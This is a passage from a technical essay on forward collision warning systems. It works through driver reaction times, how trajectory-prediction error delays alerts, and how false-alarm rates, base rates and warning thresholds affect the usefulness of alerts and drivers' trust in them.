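Drivers braked about 0.46 seconds after looking up, whichever alert they had received, so the alerts differed in how quickly they got drivers to look at the road. Drivers who avoided the crash braked 0.95 seconds after the alert on average, and those who crashed took 1.65 seconds. The number task was designed to keep drivers' eyes off the road, so these times are probably longer than they would be for a brief glance at the radio.

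Drivers responded faster in the 2005 surprise trials, where the lead vehicle braked at 0.39 g. Among drivers dialling a phone, Kiefer and colleagues measured a mean reaction time of 0.90 seconds with an alert and 1.15 seconds without one. Across seven distractions in the 1999 and 2005 trials, the 85th-percentile reaction time with an alert ranged from 1.03 to 1.22 seconds, and the 95th-percentile time ranged from 1.10 to 1.73 seconds.

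Those percentiles leave out the slowest drivers, because they exclude every trial in which the professional in the passenger seat had to step in. Video of eight such trials showed that the drivers took an average of 1.5 seconds just to look up, compared with 0.57 seconds for drivers who avoided the target themselves. A designer who relied on the published percentiles would underestimate how much time a warning must give the drivers who need it most.

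The alert's sound and the driver's experience with it also affect reaction time. A gentler sound raised the mean reaction time from 0.87 to 1.33 seconds. Five false alarms earlier in the drive raised it from 0.87 to 1.08 seconds, so prediction errors that cause false alarms can also increase the lead time a driver needs. A single false alarm seemed to help drivers who heard the gentler sound, possibly because they learned what the sound meant.

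Other estimates of driver response time fall in the same range. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites 1 to 1.5 seconds for heavy-vehicle drivers responding to a collision warning. It also cites Dozza, who found median response times of 1.38 seconds by day and 1.63 seconds at night. *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms* (Jami, Razzaghpour and colleagues, 2022) uses 1.4 seconds for simulated drivers to perceive and react, plus 0.2 seconds to change pedals.

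Because reaction times differ so much, a given lead time is enough for some drivers and too short for others. In one report for NHTSA, researchers ran recordings of real crashes and near-crashes through three warning algorithms and estimated what share of drivers could have responded to each alert in time.

A system that monitors the driver could adjust the timing of its warnings. Kiefer and colleagues suggest adding about 0.7 seconds to the assumed reaction time when the driver is looking down. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) instead models the driver as believing that the lead vehicle has kept the speed it had when the driver last looked. If the vehicle has slowed since then, the alert comes earlier.

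### Closing on a slower vehicle at steady speed

Suppose the closing speed is constant and the system sounds the alert when its estimate of TTC falls to a threshold *T*. If the system underestimates the closing speed by *e*, it calculates a TTC of *d*/(*v* − *e*), where *d* is the gap, and sounds the alert at a gap of *T*(*v* − *e*). The gap closes at the true speed *v*, so

lead time = T(v − e) / v = T − T·e/v

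If the system underestimates the closing speed *v* by *e*, the warning is late by *T*·*e*/*v*, where *T* is the time-to-collision threshold for the warning. With a threshold of 2.5 seconds and an error of 1 metre per second, the delay is 0.125 seconds at a closing speed of 20 metres per second and 0.625 seconds at 4 metres per second. An overestimate of the same size makes the warning early by the same amount.

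The delay is longest at low closing speeds, but it matters least there because the driver needs less time. The table compares the lead time with the time the driver needs, again assuming a reaction time of 1.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

| Closing speed | Needed | Lead time, no error | Lead time, 1 m/s error | Outcome with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 1.6 s | 2.5 s | 1.88 s | No contact |
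| 12 m/s | 2.4 s | 2.5 s | 2.29 s | Contact at 3.6 m/s |
| 20 m/s | 3.2 s | 2.5 s | 2.38 s | Contact at 12.8 m/s |

At 4 metres per second the driver has time to spare even after losing a quarter of the lead time. At 12 metres per second a delay of 0.2 seconds turns a near miss into a minor collision. At 20 metres per second the threshold is too short for this driver even without error. The cars would collide at 11.8 metres per second, and the error adds 1 metre per second to that speed.

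Radar measures the present closing speed directly, so much of *e* probably comes from errors in predicting how that speed will change over the next few seconds. If the error averages *e* over *T* seconds, the predicted position of the lead vehicle is *e* × *T* metres too far ahead after that time. The warning delay is therefore the along-lane displacement error at the threshold time, divided by the closing speed.

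Dividing a benchmark error by the closing speed converts it into seconds of warning delay. On NGSIM, the prediction error at three seconds was 1.61 metres for Ning and colleagues' network and 2.87 metres for constant velocity. If the whole error lay along the lane and put the lead vehicle too far ahead, an alert due three seconds before impact would be 0.40 seconds late with the network and 0.72 seconds late with constant velocity at a closing speed of 4 metres per second. At 20 metres per second, the delays would be 0.08 and 0.14 seconds. For a typical error at a high closing speed, the gain from learned prediction is smaller than the difference in reaction time between a fast and a slow driver. Atypical errors, such as those during hard braking, are more serious.

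### When the lead vehicle brakes hard

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 50 metres apart, when the lead vehicle starts to brake at 6 metres per second squared. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the gap *t* seconds after braking starts is 50 − 3*t*² metres and the closing speed is 6*t* metres per second. The gap reaches zero at *t* = √(50/3), or 4.08 seconds, just before the lead vehicle would have stopped.

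The system sounds the alert when it predicts an impact in 2.5 seconds. If the predictor expects the lead vehicle to brake at *p* metres per second squared from now on, that happens when

50 − 3t² − 2.5 × 6t − ½ × p × 2.5² = 0

The first two terms give the present gap, the third is the reduction in that gap over 2.5 seconds at the present closing speed, and the last is the reduction from further braking. A constant-velocity predictor has *p* = 0, which gives *t* = 2.29 seconds. Predicted braking of 4 metres per second squared gives *t* = 1.83 seconds, and an exact prediction, *p* = 6, gives *t* = 1.58 seconds. The lead time is 4.08 seconds minus *t*.

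The driver then takes one second to react and brakes at 8.5 metres per second squared. Braking to a stop from 25 metres per second takes 36.8 metres. The lead vehicle stops 102.1 metres ahead of where the ego vehicle was when the lead vehicle began to brake. Measured from the same point, the ego vehicle stops at 101.3 metres after the exact predictor's alert. After the other two predictors' alerts, it would need 107.5 and 118.9 metres, so in both cases it hits the stationary lead vehicle.

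| Expected braking of the lead vehicle | Alert sounds at | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (constant velocity) | 2.29 s | 1.80 s | Impact at 16.9 m/s (61 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 1.83 s | 2.25 s | Impact at 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 6 m/s² (exact) | 1.58 s | 2.50 s | Stops 0.8 m short |

Delaying the warning by a quarter of a second turns a near miss into an impact at 35 km/h. A further delay of nearly half a second raises the impact speed to 61 km/h, with about three times the energy.

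When the exact predictor triggers its alert, the forecast based on braking at 4 metres per second squared puts the lead vehicle ½ × (6 − 4) × 2.5² = 6.25 metres too far ahead 2.5 seconds later. The error is 18.75 metres for the constant-velocity forecast. Dividing these errors by the closing speed at impact, 24.5 metres per second, gives delays of 0.26 and 0.77 seconds, close to the true 0.25 and 0.70. The rule from the steady approach therefore works here too, if it uses the closing speed at impact instead of the current one.

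At that moment, the constant-velocity TTC is 4.5 seconds, although impact is only 2.5 seconds away. An engineer could compensate by raising the threshold to 4.5 seconds, but the system would then also warn drivers in many situations where nobody was braking.

In this example, the lead vehicle has already been braking for 1.58 seconds when the exact predictor gives the alert, so a constant-acceleration model with a good measurement of that braking would give the alert at the same time. A learned predictor has an advantage only if the measurement is poor or the braking is about to change.

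The example's assumptions about the driver are also optimistic. A deceleration of 8.5 metres per second squared is about 0.87 g, while the peak deceleration of alerted drivers dialling a phone in the 2005 trials averaged 0.53 g. Those drivers faced a gentler event and might have braked harder if necessary. But at 0.53 g, the impact speed is about 15 metres per second even with the exact predictor's alert, and avoiding the crash would take a lead time of 3.4 seconds. If the driver brakes at 0.87 g but takes 1.5 seconds to react, half a second longer than in the example, the impact speed with the same alert is 14 metres per second. The extra half second therefore raises the impact speed more than the error of the predictor that expects 4 metres per second squared does.

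### What else limits lead time

A system that warns only when the predicted paths meet can't give more warning than its prediction horizon, so a two-second forecast gives at most two seconds. Hu and colleagues, whose network predicts only 1.2 seconds ahead, report an average lead time of 2.8 seconds, so their alerts must depend partly on extrapolation or on the relative speed and acceleration in their risk score.

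Current highway and urban predictors look five or six seconds ahead, which is enough for most warnings, but they become less accurate the further ahead they look. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, predicted whether a car on a German motorway would change lanes within a set time. On a test set with equal numbers of cars changing lanes and keeping their lane, their best method was right 99.5 per cent of the time for the next second and 89.2 per cent for the next six seconds. Acting on longer forecasts gives more warning of a cut-in but also causes more false alarms.

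Sensor range also limits lead time. At a closing speed of *v*, a sensor that first detects an obstacle at distance *R* allows a lead time of at most *R*/*v*. With the reaction time and braking used above, a driver approaching a stationary queue at 25 metres per second needs 3.7 seconds, or 93 metres. At 35 metres per second (126 km/h), the driver needs 4.7 seconds, or 165 metres. A forward camera covers both distances by day but may not at night, and other vehicles can block its view at any time. In the tests by Forkenbrock and colleagues, the car in front hid a stationary car until the car in front swerved away.

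Any delay in detection or processing shortens the lead time by the same amount. *Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety* (2026) includes the sensors' detection time in the total response time, along with the time the driver takes to perceive the danger and act. The neural network adds very little delay. Hu and colleagues report 12.3 milliseconds per forecast for their network and 45.6 milliseconds for a larger one. A car moving at 25 metres per second covers about 0.3 and 1.1 metres in those times.

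Collecting the input can take much longer than computing the prediction. The network by Hu and colleagues uses 0.8 seconds of past motion, and the one by Ning and colleagues uses three seconds. When a car has just come into view from behind a truck, the system has not yet observed that much motion, so it must either wait or predict from a shorter track or with a simpler equation.

Some systems may also warn only after a dangerous forecast has persisted. If a system makes ten forecasts a second and requires five dangerous ones in a row, the warning comes 0.4 seconds after the first of them. Smoothing the forecasts over time is an alternative. Kılınç and colleagues found that with a filter covering just 0.2 seconds, the lane-change prediction much more often stayed correct throughout the last second before the car crossed the line.

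Even without these delays, no system can reliably predict an action the other driver has not yet decided on. In the braking example, an alert at the instant the lead vehicle begins to brake would give a maximum of 4.08 seconds of warning with a 50-metre gap, and 2.6 seconds with a 20-metre gap. To warn earlier, a system needs an earlier clue, such as brake lights further up the queue.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Risks Before They Happen*, measured how much time drivers could gain from visible clues to a hidden hazard. They collected 523 driving scenarios containing such a clue, for example a car braking for an obstacle that the ego vehicle's camera could not yet see. The median time to the collision or near-collision was 1.5 seconds from when the hazard came into view and about 2.9 seconds from the first clue. Most drivers have little time to brake in 1.5 seconds, but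 2.9 seconds would be enough in many cases. Experts chose these scenarios because they contained a clue, so the figures don't show how often clues appear before real hazards come into view.

Inferring a hidden hazard from the clues is also difficult. Liu and colleagues trained seven vision-language models to do this and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 1. The average grades for identifying the risk ranged from 0.27 to 0.45, and the models often described risks that the scene did not support.

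The stop-distance rule in *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* doesn't need to predict the lead vehicle's motion because it always assumes that vehicle is about to brake as hard as it can. The warning distance is the distance the ego vehicle covers during the driver's reaction time, plus its stopping distance, minus the lead vehicle's stopping distance. For two cars with the same speed and the same brakes, the stopping distances cancel out, leaving only the reaction distance. At 25 metres per second and with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the system would alert anyone following closer than 37.5 metres, even if the car ahead never braked.

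## False alarms and how prediction error multiplies them

The stop-distance rule gives a false alarm when it alerts a driver who is keeping pace with a car that never brakes, because no crash would have followed if the driver had not reacted. An unneeded alert warns of a real conflict that the driver is already handling, such as a queue that the driver has seen and is about to brake for. A missed alarm is a dangerous situation in which the alert sounds too late for the driver to act, or not at all.

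The same sideways prediction error can cause false alarms on one side of the car and missed warnings on the other. Unneeded alerts occur even when the prediction is perfect, because the system usually has no data on what the driver has seen.

### What researchers mean by "nuisance alert"

Researchers use the term "nuisance alert" in several senses. *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* (Jones and Hansman, 2007) defines it as an alert without which the driver would have been just as likely to avoid the hazard. This covers both false alarms and unneeded alerts. *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response* (Lees and Lee, 2007) limits the term to alerts that the designer did not intend but whose cause the driver can work out, such as a vehicle in the next lane. *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)* (Smith and Zhang, 2004)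 also applies it to random beeps, which Lees and Lee would class as false alarms.

The term "false alarm" is not used consistently either. *Tuning Collision Warning Algorithms to Individual Drivers* (Rakhshan, Pishro-Nik and colleagues, 2014) counts an alert as false whenever the driver would have reacted in time without it.

| Alert | Term used here | Lees and Lee's term |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, with nothing on the road to explain it | False alarm | False alarm |
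| Truck in the next lane | False alarm | Inadvertent or nuisance alarm |
| Car that edges into the lane and moves back | False alarm | Unnecessary alarm |
| Braking car that the driver is already watching | Unneeded alert | Unnecessary alarm |

Jones and Hansman would call all four nuisance alerts. Lees and Lee's terms depend on what the designer intended and what the driver can understand, not on whether a crash would have followed. This difference matters for their experiment, described below.

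### Why a false alarm is hard to recognise

Whether an alert was false depends on what would have happened if the driver had not reacted. But drivers nearly always react when a vehicle is close ahead, so nobody sees that outcome. An alert followed by braking and no crash could be either a prevented crash or a false alarm. Only the alerts that drivers ignore show directly what happens without a reaction, and these probably come from the least hazardous situations. Missed alarms are just as hard to count, because there is also no crash when a driver brakes in time without a warning.

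Even the phrase "had not reacted" is ambiguous. Jones and Hansman describe a car on a bend that points at a roadside object for a fraction of a second, long enough to trigger a simple system. The car would hit the object if the driver held the wheel still, but not if the driver kept following the bend. It seems more sensible to assume that the driver keeps following the bend, as before the alert, which makes this a false alarm.

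One way around the problem is to have people judge the alerts. For *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, three observers watched video of the road and the driver's face for 60 alerts from cars on public roads. They judged whether each alert was required, given how ready the driver was to react, and the majority judgment was used. Observers can consider things that a formula would miss, but they may judge an alert unnecessary because the clip ended harmlessly. Their judgments also don't distinguish false alarms from alerts the driver didn't need.

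Another way to judge an alert is simulated replay, in which software removes the driver's reaction from a recording and calculates what would have followed. This gives a definite answer for every alert, but the answer depends on the software's assumptions about how the other vehicles would move, which is the point in dispute. An alert about a braking lead vehicle counts as correct if the simulated vehicle stops, but false if it turns off the road. The other drivers would also have responded to an ego vehicle that failed to slow down.

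Rakhshan and colleagues calculate the share of false alerts from a distribution of reaction times rather than from recordings. Their system alerts a driver when the time left to react falls below a threshold, and the alert is false if the driver would have reacted within the time left. For only 1 per cent of reactions across all drivers to take longer than the threshold, it has to be 3.3 seconds, and over 60 per cent of alerts are then false. Fitting the threshold to the individual driver cuts this to 29.5 per cent. For a driver who reacts in 1.1 seconds on average, the threshold would be about 1.6 seconds. Both false-alert percentages assume that the time left is equally likely to have any value up to the threshold. The calculation also treats every situation as a real conflict, so it leaves out alarms caused by a wrong prediction.

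Researchers can also replace the unseen crash with a measurable surrogate, such as hard braking or a short time to collision. *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) describes alarms as unnecessary if the algorithm worked as designed but the driver responded little or not at all. This method works on any recording, but a driver's response doesn't reveal its cause. Drivers sometimes brake for a needless alert, which makes it look useful, and a correct alert may look unneeded because a driver absorbed in a phone ignored it.

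Combining several surrogates may help. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) studies lane-keeping systems and estimates whether the lane markings were hard to perceive, which is not directly observed. It statistically combines three imperfect indicators: the car's displayed status, the confidence of a separate perception system and the driver's control response. A similar method might suit FCW, but it would work poorly if the indicators failed together. For example, heavy rain that obscures the car's camera view would probably obscure the separate system's view too.

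### A car in the next lane

False alarms are easier to count in a made-up example, where the true paths are known. Suppose the centres of two lanes are 3.5 metres apart, and a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of each. That leaves 1.7 metres between them. The ego vehicle passes the slower car in the next lane, and the system gives an alert if it predicts that the two will overlap sideways. The sideways prediction error follows a bell curve centred on zero with a spread (standard deviation) of σ metres. A false alarm then requires an error of more than 1.7 metres towards the ego vehicle:

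chance of a false alarm = 1 − Φ(1.7 / σ)

Φ(z) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. The table assumes 100 passes an hour, each counted once, with independent errors.

| Spread of sideways error | Chance per pass | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.03% | 0.03 (one in 30 hours) |
| 0.8 m | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 m | 4.5% | 4.5 |

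Doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 metre multiplies the false alarms by about 130, because the tail of a bell curve falls steeply. Doubling an along-lane error would only double the typical shift in alert time. A designer who looked only at average displacement error would see it double, even though the driver would go from a false alarm every few weeks to several an hour.

Some of the sideways error is present before prediction begins. Zhu, Wang and Hu's *Impact on car following behavior of a forward collision warning system* lists an angle error of up to half a degree for the radar in its research cars. At 60 metres, half a degree is about 0.5 metres sideways, nearly a third of the sideways gap between the two cars.

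Small changes to the example also raise the false alarm rate sharply. If the other car drives half a metre off-centre, still well inside its lane, the gap shrinks to 1.2 metres. With a spread of 0.5 metres, the rate rises from 0.03 to 0.8 false alarms an hour. If the system instead alerts to anything that enters a zone 3.6 metres wide, the widest that NHTSA allows, the margin is 0.8 metres and the rate is 5.5 an hour.

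Counting each pass once understates the chance of a false alarm, because the system may make 20 forecasts during a two-second pass. If their errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at a spread of 0.8 metres would be 29 per cent instead of 1.7 per cent. Successive forecasts share most of their input, so the true figure would lie between the two. Requiring several forecasts of danger in a row before warning the driver prevents false alarms from brief errors, but does little about an error that lasts for the whole pass.

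The lowest figure in the table is the least reliable because it depends on the far tail of the curve, where real errors are unlikely to follow a simple formula. If a tracking fault put the other car in the wrong lane once in 1,000 passes, it would cause 0.1 false alarms an hour, three times as many as all the ordinary errors at a spread of 0.5 metres.

### A learned predictor that alerted almost every time

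The study with the three observers also tested warnings based on a learned trajectory predictor. The network used one second of past motion to predict the paths of the ego vehicle and surrounding vehicles over the next three seconds, and the system gave an alert if the predicted gap became too small. One version also accounted for what the driver had seen. The study tested the stop-distance rule for comparison. The published rates correspond to 15 alerts that the observers judged necessary and 31 they judged unnecessary, although the full set had 60.

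| Method | Alerts in the 15 necessary cases | Alerts in the 31 unnecessary cases |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 14 | 29 |
| Learned predictor with driver's gaze | 14 | 26 |
| Stop-distance rule | 6 | 5 |
| Stop-distance rule with driver's gaze | 11 | 9 |

The learned predictor warned in nearly every case that needed a warning, but only because it warned in nearly every case. When the lead vehicle slowed, the network often predicted that the lead vehicle would stop but not that the ego vehicle would slow down too, so the predicted gap shrank unrealistically. The researchers attribute this to the training data, a large set of ordinary traffic recordings with few examples of one vehicle responding closely to another. They had too few FCW-like recordings to retrain the network.

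This explanation is only partly convincing. An FCW system should assume that an inattentive driver will not slow down, so the half of the forecast that made this assumption may have been right for a warning even though it was wrong as a prediction. The clearer mistake was to predict a full stop from ordinary slowing. Some of the 29 alerts may also have been unneeded rather than false, since the observers' labels don't separate the two. A system already on the road had given an alert in all of these cases, which made them harder than ordinary traffic. The network would therefore alert in less than 94 per cent of everything it met.

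### Why most alerts are wrong when danger is rare

Even a much better detector gives mostly false alarms if dangerous situations are rare enough. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) made this argument before FCW was common. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and a system gives an alert in 90 per cent of dangerous situations and 1 per cent of safe ones. In 100,000 situations, it gives correct alerts in 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 1,000 false alarms in the 99,990 safe ones, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alerts are correct.

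In general, if *p* is the share of situations that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the system catches and *f* the false-positive rate,

share of alerts that are right = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Catching every dangerous situation would raise the share of alerts that are right only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. For half of the alerts to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in about 11,000 safe situations. In the lane example, even a predictor with an error spread of 0.5 metres gives a false alarm in 0.03 per cent of passes, almost four times that rate.

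Actual crashes are rarer still. Smith and Zhang cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision once in 25 years. For someone who drives an hour a day, 25 years is about 9,000 hours of driving, so a system with one false alarm an hour would give about 9,000 false alarms for each crash it had a chance to prevent. The true ratio is less extreme because near-crashes deserve an alert too, but Smith and Zhang still expect that nuisance alerts at more than one an hour would outnumber appropriate ones "by several orders of magnitude".

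### How the unit changes the verdict

A system with a 1 per cent false-positive rate can look excellent or useless, depending on the unit used to report its false alarms. The table assumes that the system encounters 100 situations an hour and that its owner drives for an hour a day.

| Measure | Result | Impression |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% of safe situations | Right in 99 safe situations out of 100 |
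| Share of alerts that are false | 99.1% | Almost every alert is wrong |
| False alarms per hour | 1 | Tolerable in a short test |
| False alarms per week | 7 | Far above an industry guideline |

According to Smith and Zhang, the J2400 guideline recommends less than one nuisance alert a week. They also describe a short 1996 test by Lerner and colleagues, in which cars gave random beeps at up to four an hour. Drivers rated the annoyance of the highest rate at 3.85 on a nine-point scale where 5 meant "tolerable". But the beeps had nothing to do with safety, and drivers earned $4 each time they pressed a button in response to a genuine alert.

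Drivers were less patient with a working FCW system. In early data from a field test, the first 15 drivers received only about 1.5 alerts an hour but tended to call the system unreliable. Smith and Zhang suggest that the novelty had worn off and that drivers noticed that few of the alerts were useful. If so, the share of alerts that are false may predict a driver's opinion better than the number of alerts per hour.

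The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how often situations are dangerous. Moving the same system to streets where one situation in 1,000 is dangerous raises that share from 0.9 to 8.3 per cent. The number of false alarms an hour depends on how busy the road is. A false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent produces 1.5 false alarms an hour in city traffic with 300 situations an hour, while a rate of 2 per cent produces 0.4 an hour on a quiet road with 20.

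The false-alarm rate depends on the unit being counted. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tested alarms that predict when a driver will take over from an assistance system. At one setting, the false-alarm rate was 5.3 per cent when the researchers counted short intervals and 10.0 per cent when they counted longer windows. Neither figure is a rate per hour of driving.

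A percentage from a set of trials can be even harder to interpret. *REACT* (2025) reports 0 per cent false alarms and 0 per cent misses for a collision-avoidance system, but these figures are a poor guide to a month of driving. If a system gives no false alarms in 20 safe trials, for example, its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In traffic with 100 such situations an hour, that rate would mean 14 false alarms an hour.

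### What false alarms do to drivers

Parasuraman and colleagues argued that drivers would turn against a system whose alerts were mostly false, as people had done with other alarm technologies. Engineers call this the cry-wolf effect. The paper was an analysis, not an experiment, and later experiments only partly support its argument.

Lees and Lee tested 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator. One group had no warning system, and another had a system that alerted them only in five critical events. Two further groups received the same five correct alerts plus 12 wrong ones. The wrong alerts had no apparent cause for one of these groups, while for the other they accompanied harmless events, such as a vehicle drifting into the lane and moving back. All the wrong alerts were false alarms in the strict sense, because no crash would have followed.

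Drivers responded more strongly to alerts that accompanied a harmless event than to alerts without a cause. They braked for 35 per cent of the alerts without a cause and slowed by 0.23 metres per second on average. When the alert accompanied a harmless event, they braked 82 per cent of the time and slowed by 3.35 metres per second. By the surrogate measure of driver response, most of these harmless events would have counted as real threats.

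The alerts without a cause also weakened drivers' response to later correct ones. In four of the five critical events, drivers who had received them slowed less and swerved more often than those with the accurate system, much like drivers with no system. They rated their trust in the system at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the accurate system. In the fifth event, which developed very suddenly, the groups did not differ measurably. Each group had only 16 drivers, and 12 wrong alerts in a 27-minute drive is far more than a car on the road would give. In the 2005 surprise trials, however, five false alarms were enough to slow drivers' reactions.

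Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, found that false alarms can cancel the benefit of a warning. In their first experiment, 46 drivers watched short dashcam clips, all containing a hazard, and pressed a key to show which side it was on. A beep half a second before the hazard sped up responses by about 0.4 seconds, and even a beep 0.1 seconds after the hazard helped. In the second experiment, with 48 new drivers, half of the clips contained no hazard, and some of those had a beep anyway. The beeps no longer helped drivers detect real hazards, whether the beeps were right in 80 per cent of trials or 50 per cent.

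Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may tolerate a certain number of false alarms rather than a certain rate. Even the more reliable version gave 20 false alarms in a session, while several simulator studies in which drivers kept responding to imperfect warnings had eight or fewer. But besides changing the false alarms, the second experiment halved the share of clips with a hazard. The participants were also watching closely and located about 93 per cent of the hazards correctly, so warnings could help them only a little. Lees and Lee's results suggest that distracted drivers still benefit. In their simulator, distracted drivers with the most error-prone system lifted off the accelerator sooner than those with no system.

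Drivers' immediate response to a false alarm is usually mild. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two thirds of drivers lifted off the accelerator after a false warning, but only 6.2 per cent braked. Drivers may react more strongly to false alarms from a very reliable system, so making false alarms rarer could make each one more disruptive. *Dynamic Vibrotactile Signals for Forward Collision Avoidance Warning Systems* reports frequent braking after false alarms in a laboratory task and suggests that participants had learned to trust the signal.

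A short experiment can't show how many drivers would eventually switch a system off. Song and Wolfe think drivers are likely to do so if false alarms are frequent, but their own evidence shows people ignoring the beeps.

### When a wrong alert does some good

Some wrong alerts seem to help. In Lees and Lee's simulator study, drivers whose wrong alerts accompanied harmless events rated their trust in the system at 3.8 out of 5, at least as high as drivers with the accurate system. They also braked more often in the later critical events. Lees and Lee attribute this to drivers seeing what had triggered each alert and so learning how the system worked. *Use, perceptions, and benefits of automotive technologies among aging drivers* describes similar findings for older drivers, who were more forgiving of false alarms when they understood the cause.

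Early alerts may also keep drivers attentive. Jones and Hansman compared a system that gave only a late alert with versions that added an earlier, more cautious one. Drivers with the early alert avoided more hazards, although such an alert must often sound for conflicts that resolve on their own. Drivers also said they trusted the versions with the early alert.

The evidence on following distance is mixed. Zhu and colleagues describe a test-track study by Ben-Yaacov and others in which 30 drivers kept a longer distance after briefly using a deliberately imperfect warning system. In Zhu and colleagues' own study of 60 drivers in Shanghai, drivers followed the car ahead 0.24 seconds more closely when a commercial warning system was on, but did not spend more time at very short distances.

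Kaß ran four simulator studies on unnecessary alarms, mostly in situations where the driver could tell that a conflict would resolve itself. Drivers responded moderately at first and less with each repetition, but the alarms did not reduce their overall acceptance of the system. Kaß considers the effects "rather uncritical". The weakening response is still a concern if it carries over to necessary alarms. Also, the field-test drivers who called their system unreliable had used it for longer than a simulator session.

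All of these benefits depend on the driver seeing a reason for the alert, which could be a problem for learned predictors. When a constant-velocity system gives a false alarm, the cause is often visible, such as a car ahead slowing to turn off. A learned predictor may give one because it predicts that a car in the next lane will cut in. If that car stays in its lane, the driver sees nothing unusual. Lees and Lee warned in 2007 that a more complex algorithm could reduce false alarms and still undermine trust, because more of the remaining ones might make no sense to the driver.

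## The warning threshold as a trade between early warnings and false alarms

An engineer can remove many false alarms by making the system wait longer before it warns the driver. Forecasts improve as the predicted impact gets closer, and many apparent conflicts resolve in the meantime. But waiting also shortens the driver's warning time.

### Why earlier warnings cause more false alarms

An earlier warning requires a longer forecast. The 2025 survey *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* puts the boundary between short-term and long-horizon prediction at about 2 seconds and describes growing uncertainty beyond it. When two cars are closing at 10 metres per second, even a warning at the latest time NHTSA accepts requires a forecast longer than 2 seconds.

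Warning sooner can quickly increase false alarms, as the earlier example of a slower car in the next lane shows. The sideways gap between the two cars is 1.7 metres, so a false overlap occurs only if the prediction error towards the ego vehicle is larger than 1.7 metres. We assume that the errors follow a bell curve whose spread grows by 0.4 metres for each second of prediction horizon.

| Horizon | Assumed spread | Chance of a false overlap |
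|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.4 m | 1 in 94,000 |
| 2 s | 0.8 m | 1 in 60 |
| 3 s | 1.2 m | 1 in 13 |
| 4 s | 1.6 m | 1 in 7 |

The assumed spread is several times larger than the sideways errors that Alipour Sormoli and colleagues measured on highD, but those tracks came from drone footage. According to the survey, most predictors assume error-free past tracks, which a car's own sensors can't supply. The spread on a real car is probably between the measured errors and the assumed spread. A smaller spread would lower every figure in the table, but the chance of a false overlap would still rise steeply with the horizon.

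An early alert leaves more time for the situation to change, even with a perfect forecast of the present danger. The lead vehicle may turn off, or the driver may brake as planned. Jones and Hansman consider a car approaching a stationary object at 60 mph. With braking at 0.8 g, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs the alert 3.2 seconds before impact, and one who reacts in 3 seconds needs it about 4.7 seconds before. If the designer chooses the earlier alert to protect the driver who reacts more slowly, the other driver will often hear it before starting to brake for a hazard already in view.

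### The curve a moving threshold traces

Each warning threshold produces two rates, the share of dangerous situations in which the system gives an alert and the share of safe situations in which it does (the false-positive rate). Plotting this pair for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. As the threshold becomes more lenient, both rates rise from zero, where the system never alerts, to one, where it alerts in every situation.

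Suppose a car in the next lane either stays there, 1.7 metres away, or cuts in far enough to overlap the ego vehicle's path by 0.3 metres. The system predicts the sideways gap and warns if the predicted gap is below a threshold. The table compares two predictors, one with an error spread of 1 metre and the other with a spread of 0.5 metres.

| Alert if the predicted gap is below | Missed cut-ins, 1 m spread | False-positive rate, 1 m spread | Missed cut-ins, 0.5 m spread | False-positive rate, 0.5 m spread |
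|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 38% | 4.5% | 27% | 0.03% |
| 0.5 m | 21% | 12% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 1.0 m | 10% | 24% | 0.5% | 8% |

With any predictor, changing the threshold reduces either missed alarms or false alarms and increases the other. Halving the spread of the prediction errors lowers both rates at every threshold. The engineer can use this improvement to get fewer missed alarms, fewer false alarms or an earlier alert. The threshold may still need to change to get the most from the better predictor. If the threshold stays at zero, for example, the better predictor misses 27 per cent of the cut-ins while causing almost no false alarms.

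*Multi-Pedestrian Safety Warning at Urban Intersections Use Case of Digital Twin* (2026) tested TTC thresholds between 0.1 and 1.2 seconds for pedestrian warnings in simulated traffic. The study's best-rated threshold, 1.1 seconds, caught 95.8 per cent of the dangerous cases, but with a false-positive rate of 40 per cent. Many drivers need about 1.1 seconds just to react, so a useful warning would have to come earlier, which would probably cause even more false alarms.

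Jones and Hansman extend the curve to include the driver. They plot the probability that an alert leads to a successful escape against the probability that it is unnecessary. Drivers who hear too many unnecessary alerts may stop responding, which lowers the curve. A threshold that looks good in the first week may therefore perform worse after a few months.

### Weighing a missed alarm against a false one

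The costs of the two errors determine which point on the curve is best. Let *p* be the probability of a crash if the driver does not react. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, and C_miss is the cost of staying silent before a crash that an alert would have prevented. Giving an alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alert is the cheaper choice when

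p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

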